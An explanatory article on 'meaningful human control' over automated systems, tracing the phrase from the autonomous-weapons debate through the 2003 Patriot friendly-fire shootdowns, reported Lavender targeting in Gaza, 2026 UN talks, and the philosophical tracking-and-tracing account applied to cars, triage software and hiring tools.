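# Meaningful human control as a general principle for overseeing AI systems

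## Where the phrase comes from and what it asks for

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time, authority and responsibility over an automated system for its outcomes to be attributable to them. British disarmament campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 as a demand about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person stepping in. Writers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software, government algorithms and AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take many actions to pursue a goal with little step-by-step instruction. These writers share the worry that an organisation can assign a person to oversee a machine, give them an approve button, and still have nobody who really decides.

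### A quarrel with the Ministry of Defence

The campaigners belonged to Article 36, an organisation named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review new weapons. The group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013, the same date as the group's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The phrase started with the group's paper *Killer Robots* (2013).

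The paper is mostly about two British statements that were hard to reconcile. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Two years earlier, his ministry had written in a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that once a drone could find targets and report them to a supervisor, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

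The two statements clash only if "human control" means something fairly demanding. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and on a loose reading that person is in control. Article 36 answered that setting parameters is clearly not enough, and asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. It named three minimum requirements:

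- The operator and the planners need information: about the target area, about why anyone or anything has proposed this particular object as a target, about the aims of the mission, and about what the weapon will do there, both at once and later.
- A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action.
- The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the result.

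The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about target and context. The group acknowledged that some existing weapons make this harder to apply, such as anti-missile guns on ships, which already fire at whatever matches their sensors' criteria. The usual argument that these guns are lawful is that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long it is active. Article 36 complained that the ministry gave no guidance on how to set those limits.

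This rests on an argument about law. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no formula defines "excessive". The ministry treated this as a hard problem for a machine to solve. Article 36 replied that the rule requires a moral judgement by someone who could choose to break it, so handing that judgement to software would change the nature of the law. That objection would apply even if the software were very accurate, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the law's only purpose is to reduce civilian deaths.

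Later papers best explain the word "meaningful". In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, makes this one of the concept's two founding premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. Such a person may have every right to refuse, but they know nothing that could lead them to refuse. The weapon would fire the same shots if the computer were connected directly to the trigger.

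*Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, an essay from the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, credits Moyes, who ran Article 36, with personally coining the phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credit his organisation with putting the idea at the centre of the weapons debate, and cite the April 2013 paper. The term was already five years old when Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave it a philosophical theory in a 2018 article. Readers who come from AI ethics often meet the phrase there first and could easily take the two for its inventors. The theory requires that a system respond to human reasons ("tracking") and that some person understand it and be able to answer for it ("tracing").

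### What the control consists of

In 2015 two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, wrote a primer on the phrase for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed three conditions. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They should also have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful. Finally, engineers should have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors trained its operators, so that control over it is effective. These conditions are meant to preserve accountability, because a commander who decides consciously and knows enough can remain legally answerable for the decision. Testing and training were not on Article 36's list, and adding them makes part of the control depend on work that other people finish long before the operator uses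 the weapon.

Roff and Moyes took this further. Their four elements are:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

They wanted these to apply before, during and after the use of force, so the requirement covers designers and purchasing officials as well as the soldier. Accountability falls first on whoever activates the technology based on the available information, and then on the organisations that built and supplied the system.

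They conceded that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that when a system acts faster than people can react, another system or process may intervene. No human can intervene within picoseconds, so at that speed human control can only mean that people chose the safeguard well in advance and understood what it would do.

They also insisted that control exist at the level of the single attack, where somebody must apply the law to particular facts. A general's broad order is not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person tells it to. They admitted that the law doesn't settle how far apart the targets of one "attack" may be or how long it may last. A government could therefore loosen the requirement without breaking it by calling a week of strikes across a province one attack. They opposed this on practical grounds, because a commander can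 predict less as the area widens and the time lengthens.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase was already spreading without "over individual attacks", so some people meant control over weapon systems in general and others meant control over particular functions. Roff and Moyes did not mind some openness, which critics call vagueness, because they regarded "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still had to work out what control they wanted.

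### The clerk with 400 files

The difference between presence and control is as clear in an office as on a battlefield. In a benefits agency that uses software to decide claims, for example, a clerk might have to approve every decision before it goes out, with 400 arriving on an ordinary day.

A clerk who has to approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each file, or 63 with an hour off for lunch and breaks. Suppose that reading a claim properly takes five minutes. In the seven working hours, the clerk can then read 84 files and has to approve the other 316 more or less blind. If the software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, it makes eight bad decisions a day, and a clerk who picks the 84 files at random will on average read fewer than two of them.

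This clerk has *formal control*, which is the role or legal power to approve, stop or change what a system does. *Substantive control* is the practical ability to tell when the system is wrong and change the outcome in time. The clerk has substantive control over at most 84 files, and perhaps none. If the screen shows only a name and a recommendation, an hour per file would not help. A full dossier would not help much either if the clerk's manager treated every *override* (a decision to depart from what the system recommended or was about to do) as a mistake to explain.

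Even a clerk with enough time and information may fail to catch errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine did not flag. The clerk may approve a refusal that would have seemed odd coming from a colleague, or overlook a missing document because no warning appeared. The habit is understandable, since a clerk who always agrees with this software will be right 98 per cent of the time. Amoroso and Tamburrini want armies to train operators against automation bias, and want weapons to provide explanations of their proposed targets that humans can understand. They conceded in 2019 that engineers could not yet adequately provide such explanations for the more advanced learning systems.

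Two more terms describe the person's role. The clerk is *in the loop* because each action needs a person's approval. If the letters went out automatically while the clerk watched and could stop any of them, the clerk would be *on the loop*. Being in the loop is often safer, since nothing happens by default. But someone on the loop who watches ten decisions a day with the files open has more substantive control than the clerk, who handles 400.

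For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out a finer scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks within the mission someone set at activation, and no person has any further part.

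The clerk's job is equivalent to level 3 for weapons, where a person only approves the machine's choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default, so on their view approval alone is normally too little control. They would allow it where people had already picked the targets during planning and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. Supervision with a veto might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering over an area in search of targets, call for more human control.

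They chose this sliding scale after rejecting two simpler answers. The Dutch government had held that humans exercise control when they plan an attack, which they thought far too permissive for a weapon that searches for targets for hours while the situation below it changes. They also thought a single strict rule for every weapon would be excessive for a missile defence system. The scale is sensible, but it is much less simple than the original phrase because states would have to agree on each exception.

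### From weapons to cars, clinics and AI policy

People began using the phrase outside the weapons debate around 2018. That year's Delft article covered self-driving cars as well as weapons. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, adopted meaningful human control as a principle for AI in general and acknowledged that it came from arms control. In 2019 Tamburrini and several robotics researchers and surgeons applied the term to surgical robots. In 2020 Matthias Braun and other ethicists applied it to software that advises doctors. These are early uses but may not be the first. By winter 2024 Project Ploughshares listed self-driving cars and medicine alongside weapons as areas where people discuss the idea.

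### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have debated the idea mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created a formal expert group (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). On 4 September 2026 that group agreed a set of elements for a possible instrument. By then negotiators were using other terms than "meaningful human control". The December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch asked states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Delegates that evening were speaking of "control and human judgment". According to an automatic United Nations transcript,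 Turkey stated that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, covers a preparatory meeting days later. There Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes. Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

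The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee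 of the Red Cross kept to the older phrase during the conference, urging states in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to "preserve meaningful human control". For now, each government decides, within the existing laws of war, how much control its operators must have, roughly as Russia had asked in September.

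## Weapons operators with the final say: Patriot missiles in 2003 and target lists in Gaza

The Patriot is an American air defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A person has the final say in both modes, but in the opening weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

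Two decades later, journalists alleged that Israeli officers were approving strikes on people in Gaza selected by a computer system, and that they did very little checking first. Much less is established about this case than about the Patriot shootdowns, which official inquiries investigated and described in at least published summaries. The public evidence on Gaza consists of unnamed witnesses' accounts, outside analysis and an official denial.

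### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait, at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their radar as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen instantly.

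This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry. The Patriot computer had classified the plane by its flight profile and its failure to answer. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known threat in Iraq.

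The Patriot crew lacked almost everything that might have contradicted the symbol. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for a broken IFF. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

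The board also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had held their fire, because the plane's flight path was about to change. This was harder to see at the time, and waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been right.

### The F/A-18

Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

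On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's account of what happened next. One battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and alerted the air defence command centre, which also classified the jet's track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

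In Hawley's version, by contrast, electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

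These accounts disagree about whether anybody decided to fire, and the question is not settled. In Central Command's version, people at three stations convinced one another to make the wrong decision. In Hawley's, nobody made the decision, and a precaution meant to give people a second look set off the launch. His version explains how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, which Central Command's published summary left open. But he published it fourteen years later, in what he called a mostly personal story, and he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992.

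### Training to trust the machine

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the misidentification on the plane's IFF, but the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, including the battery's firing doctrine and training. After the second shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight, and Central Command eventually decided against any discipline. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

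The crews had largely done what the Army had taught them. The RAF board wrote that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had covered generic threats and included little on how to recognise a false alarm.

Hawley traced this habit back to the origins of automatic mode. Its logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a computer had to run the battle and there was little else in the sky to mistake for a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. The Army was pleased with the result and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot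 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent twelve years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought that a largely automatic system with trusting operators suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The panel judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine. But two of Patriot's eleven engagements were against allied aircraft. Nearly one in five engagements was therefore a mistake, even though there was only about one for every 20,000 sorties. Operators could watch the system correctly ignore friendly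 aircraft for weeks and still have little reason to trust it when it proposed to fire.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. The Air Force had already gone further after the second shootdown and barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observed that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. He does not always oppose automatic mode, because a crew that insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed by dozens of missiles at once. Tighter human control might have saved both aircraft in 2003, but it might lead to more deaths on the ground in a heavier bombardment.

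The Army later added more oversight to firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and that crews in tests still made similar errors when events did not go as expected. In his experience, the official requirement for "positive human control" had made little difference, because people thought that not much more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated system.

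Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that this goes well beyond Patriot. The two political scientists catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four, including Patriot, that had brought down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft. They found that as militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with less to do in general but an impossibly complex job in an emergency. This change built up over decades of upgrades, without any government announcing it as policy. Bode and Watts think that militaries now accept this reduced role as normal, while diplomats are still debating what the human role should be.

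They set three conditions for control over a targeting decision: the operator must understand the system's workings and weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on at least the last two. The four close studies are all of failures, so they are better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails, and they cannot show how often sceptical operators prevented a failure.

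### Lavender

The Gaza dispute is about what the people in the chain of command examined. Neither side claims that the software launched strikes by itself. Even +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to the magazine's reports on Lavender, stressed that a human chain of command puts the tools to use.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The organisation pieced this together from press reports, interviews, a 2023 presentation by an officer of Israel's signals intelligence unit and a 2021 book by the unit's head. It believes the tool in the presentation was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Such a tool starts with people the military already suspects, finds characteristics they share in surveillance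 data, and looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. The book's examples include belonging to a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people in a war zone may do for ordinary reasons.

Officers reportedly choose the score above which a person can become a target. Lowering that score adds weaker cases to the list before anyone has reviewed a file.

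The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OPT/Israel* summarises +972 Magazine's allegation that Lavender at one stage selected 37,000 potential targets without enough human oversight to verify them. The most repeated allegation, that an officer took about twenty seconds to approve a name, is unconfirmed. If both numbers were right, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A quick approval doesn't prove that nobody checked, since an analyst may already have spent a day on the file.

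The Israeli military says that the earlier checking does happen. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) called it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and denied that it is a list of people its forces may attack. Under the IDF's rules, a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. After an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm, an operational commander decides whether to strike. The rules do not allow an entry in Lavender to be the sole basis for an attack.

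This procedure is much fuller than the one the journalists described, but the statement gives only the rules, not how long analysts spend on a target or how often they reject a suggestion. A rule against relying solely on Lavender would also be easy to satisfy on paper if a hurried analyst could add one more weak source to the file. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) reported that the military had not responded to a letter of detailed questions sent that May.

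Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and could not document when or where the Israeli military used it, or how much other intelligence went into each decision. It did confirm that the military uses a tool with the functions of "Where's Daddy?", which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often a family home, according to press reports. A commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, first thought that such tools had a limited role, but after later press reports he concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the military had used them more for speed than for accuracy. Because he was responding to those reports, his conclusion does not independently confirm them.

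The available evidence establishes that Lavender exists, that it helps analysts find suspects, and that Israeli rules require human approval. It neither proves nor rules out the serious allegation of lax checking.

### Where control was lost

The clearest failure in the Tornado case was that the Patriot crew lacked information. The RAF board found that a single encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, so the crew needed one more fact rather than better judgement. Such information is harder to supply for Lavender. If Human Rights Watch is right about the technology, an analyst can look up a suspect's phone records but cannot see how the software weighed them, and civilians have no signal they could send to clear themselves.

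The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they believed a missile was on its way. An officer approving names on a target list usually faces no such deadline, and any hurry comes mostly from how many targets commanders want and how soon. If the twenty-second figure is accurate, the military could have given officers more time by asking for fewer targets or assigning more analysts.

The inquiries found that the Patriot crews' training was inadequate because they had practised firing quickly far more than questioning what the screen showed. The IDF says its analysts are trained and authorised for the work, but it is unclear from this whether anyone tests them with deliberately false suggestions.

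*Pressure to agree* is the hardest of these to see from outside, because it leaves the operator's legal authority unchanged. Patriot crews worked under commanders who thought the system was reliable, and according to Central Command, the F/A-18 was shot down because each station took the others' reports as confirmation. Adding people did not help, because they were not checking independently. The three Israeli approvals would have the same weakness if the intelligence officer and the commander mostly assumed that the analyst had checked the target. Automation bias could affect the analyst too, especially when many targets are demanded. Rechecking a sample of approved names after the strikes and counting the errors would be one test, but IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, lists a lack of post-operation assessments among critics' concerns.

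## A philosophical account meant for every autonomous system: tracking and tracing

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired deliberately, yet it would be odd to say that they controlled the outcome. Philosophers who study free will discuss similar cases in which people act on purpose but under the influence of a phobia or a drug. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses that literature to define control over any machine that works without step-by-step instruction, which would include AI agents as well as weapons and cars. Under this definition, a system must meet two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

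### Guidance control

Both conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of what makes people morally responsible for ordinary actions. In this theory, a person has *guidance control* over an action if the process that leads to it, called the mechanism, is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism is responsive enough if, in a fairly broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may agree that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. He lacks guidance control over staying in, because he cannot act even on a reason he accepts.

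People make a mechanism their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose a random mechanism. Victims of brainwashing may respond very well to reasons that are somebody else's rather than their own.

The theory is compatibilist, which means that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary physical causes. A compatibilist can therefore treat a computer as one more part of the mechanism through which a person acts. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, it might disappear whenever someone left a decision to a computer. The theory has critics, including Todd and Tognazzini (2008) in *A Problem for Guidance Control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used it only as a starting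 point and took no side on whether it is right about responsibility in general.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, no matter how many layers of software separate a person from the system's effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make "responds" precise.

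Their example is a tennis fan who sees Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is champion. Federer does win this year's final, but the fan was watching a recording of last year's, shown because rain had interrupted play. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick argues that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different.

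The same test applies to a weapon whose operators want to spare children:

- If there were children at the target, the system would register them.
- If there were no children, it would not register any.
- If the operators' moral reasons changed, the system's behaviour would change to match.

The first two lines are about facts and the third is about reasons, and tracking needs both. A system with a good record can still fail to track. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The Patriot computer failed similarly, because it would have shown the same symbol for a real missile as it did for the Tornado.

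No real system meets the condition in every imaginable case, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Engineers can make the condition easier to meet by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet it on a road that keeps cyclists out.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

Tracing develops the idea of ownership. In everyday life it connects an outcome to something the same person did earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. With machines, the connection often runs through several people. The condition requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

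- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

An airline pilot normally defers to the collision avoidance system in an emergency that leaves no time to think. His responsibility therefore starts earlier, with checking that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. An accident traces back to him if he could have checked and didn't, and to the engineers or inspectors if he did everything he could and the design was at fault. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks feasible.

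The condition is meant to prevent a *responsibility gap*, where nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Andreas Matthias wrote about such gaps in 2004 in connection with machines that learn, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow used them to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that a just war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for each death. If an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are its designers and programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. Sparrow thought none of them could fairly be held responsible and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist.

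Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that responsibility gaps are real but avoidable, and that they arise when knowledge and responsibility end up with different people. Programmers may know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, because of poor training, overestimates the weapon. Although everyone means well, the weapon is outside meaningful human control because no one meets both parts of the tracing condition.

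A new law that makes the commander liable would not fix this, because it would not help her understand the weapon any better. The two philosophers doubted that commanders in 2018 could meet either part. Before each deployment, a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate within the law in that place, whether the enemy could hijack its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

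### The car that brakes perfectly

Tracking does not specify which of a person's many reasons a system should respond to. In 2020 Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci arranged these reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to what the machine does, such as a driver's intention to brake. Distal reasons are more general and further away, such as the plan to get home safely or a society's traffic laws.

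If only proximal reasons counted, a car that always brakes when the driver presses the pedal would be under full control. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a lorry that was crossing the road. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, but it did not respond to his intention to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry. It also could not detect that he was unready to take over, which would have been a reason to slow down and stop in the emergency lane.

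Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the car respond better to such plans. They sketched a rule that the car should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a tired driver called John comes upon a crash and tries to accelerate past it. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home. They did not advocate building such cars, and they left it to policymakers to decide which reasons should win. Suryana (2026) has continued the work on cars at Delft in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*.

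### A triage system that meets one condition

A hospital can easily meet one condition without the other. Suppose an emergency department uses software to decide the order in which doctors see patients, and extensive tests show that the order is right. The system tracks the reasons that matter in triage. A patient moves up when her breathing gets worse. A man with chest pain is near the top, but would have been near the bottom if the pain had come from a pulled muscle. If the doctors decided to give more weight to the risk of sepsis, the order would change to reflect that.

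The engineers at the company that sold the software know how it works and what could make it fail, but their contract makes the hospital responsible for patients, so they don't consider the patients further. The consultant in charge accepts that responsibility but has only a vague idea of what the software does. Nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition. The patients may be fine for years. Then the hospital buys thermometers that report in Fahrenheit, the software treats the readings as Celsius, and nobody is in a position to foresee the problem.

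A second hospital has the opposite problem. Its consultant has studied her software and knows that it estimates urgency from the cost of each patient's past treatment, and she has accepted responsibility for the results in writing. Tracing holds, but tracking fails, because the software would not move a sicker patient up the list if that patient had never been able to afford much treatment. If that patient dies in the waiting room, there is no responsibility gap, but better software might have prevented the death.

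### Whose reasons, and which humans

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that the word "reasons" in this theory is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Research on tracking mostly discusses drivers' intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

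Veluwenkamp thinks the tracking condition should be about normative reasons, because guidance control is about them too. An addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. But she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

The 2018 account is unclear about which reasons a system must respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If only normative reasons count, however, the weapon fails the tracking condition, because nothing in it responds to the strong reasons against the attack. The commander would still be guilty, but of what a weapon did outside meaningful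 human control, which is awkward for a concept designed to keep control and responsibility together.

Normative reasons are also harder to attribute to a particular person. Some defenders of the theory expect tracking to show who is responsible, so that if the car responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is responsible for it. But classical utilitarians hold that everyone has the same moral reason, to bring about the most happiness. An operator and a designer would then have identical reasons, and a system's response to those reasons would not show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp gives defenders three options. They could reject moral theories of this kind, although many people hold them. They could use motivating reasons instead and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.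 This last option would change the theory little, since the tracing condition already requires a particular person.

In 2023 Scott Robbins analyzed the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. "Meaningful" may describe the human, since someone without medical training is not qualified to control software that reads X-rays. It may describe the control, as it did for Article 36. It may also refer to what is meaningful in life, such as what counts as good or beautiful, which Robbins does not want machines to decide. "Control" can apply to the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the settings in which people may use the system.

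The word "human" widens the debate most, because it may mean not only the designer, the operator or the government but also the person the system affects. A cyclist can catch a driver's eye to make sure he has seen her, and she loses that control when software drives the car. Eyal Weizman, who investigates war crimes, lost his US visa waiver after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat, and neither he nor the analyst he spoke to could do much about it. The analyst said he did not know why Weizman had been flagged, and that finding out would require fifteen years of Weizman's travel history.

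Robbins also notes that "human" could just mean human-like. He puts the tracking condition under this meaning because a machine could meet it without any person taking part in a particular decision. This is fair for tracking by itself. Tracing does require a person, but that person may have finished work on the system years ago.

### Four properties for engineers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" from the definition alone, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties that are more practical in *Meaningful human control*. They used automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples.

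- *A moral operating domain.* Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving works. Designers should also specify what the system ought and ought not to do, and keep it within those limits.
- *Compatible representations.* People and software need matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A car is in danger if the driver thinks the software is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge.
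- *Ability and authority.* The people responsible must be able to influence the system while it runs, including by overruling it.
- *Links between actions and decisions.* People who make morally important choices about a system should know at the time that they are responsible, and investigators should later be able to get from an outcome back to those choices.

The third property comes with an ordering taken from earlier work on human–machine systems:

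ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks over which they have authority. A manager who signs off on the software's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has full authority but very little ability. The benefits clerk with 400 files has the same problem, and under this rule it is unfair to hold the clerk responsible for the unread ones, even if the job description does.

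The fourth property requires organisations to log the relevant human decisions. Such a log could also protect people by helping them prove that they met their reasonable control obligations at the critical stage, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests would make accountability clearer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each is a matter of degree, and their paper gives no general threshold. This makes the list more useful for finding what a system lacks than for certifying that it is under control.

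### If nobody can stop it

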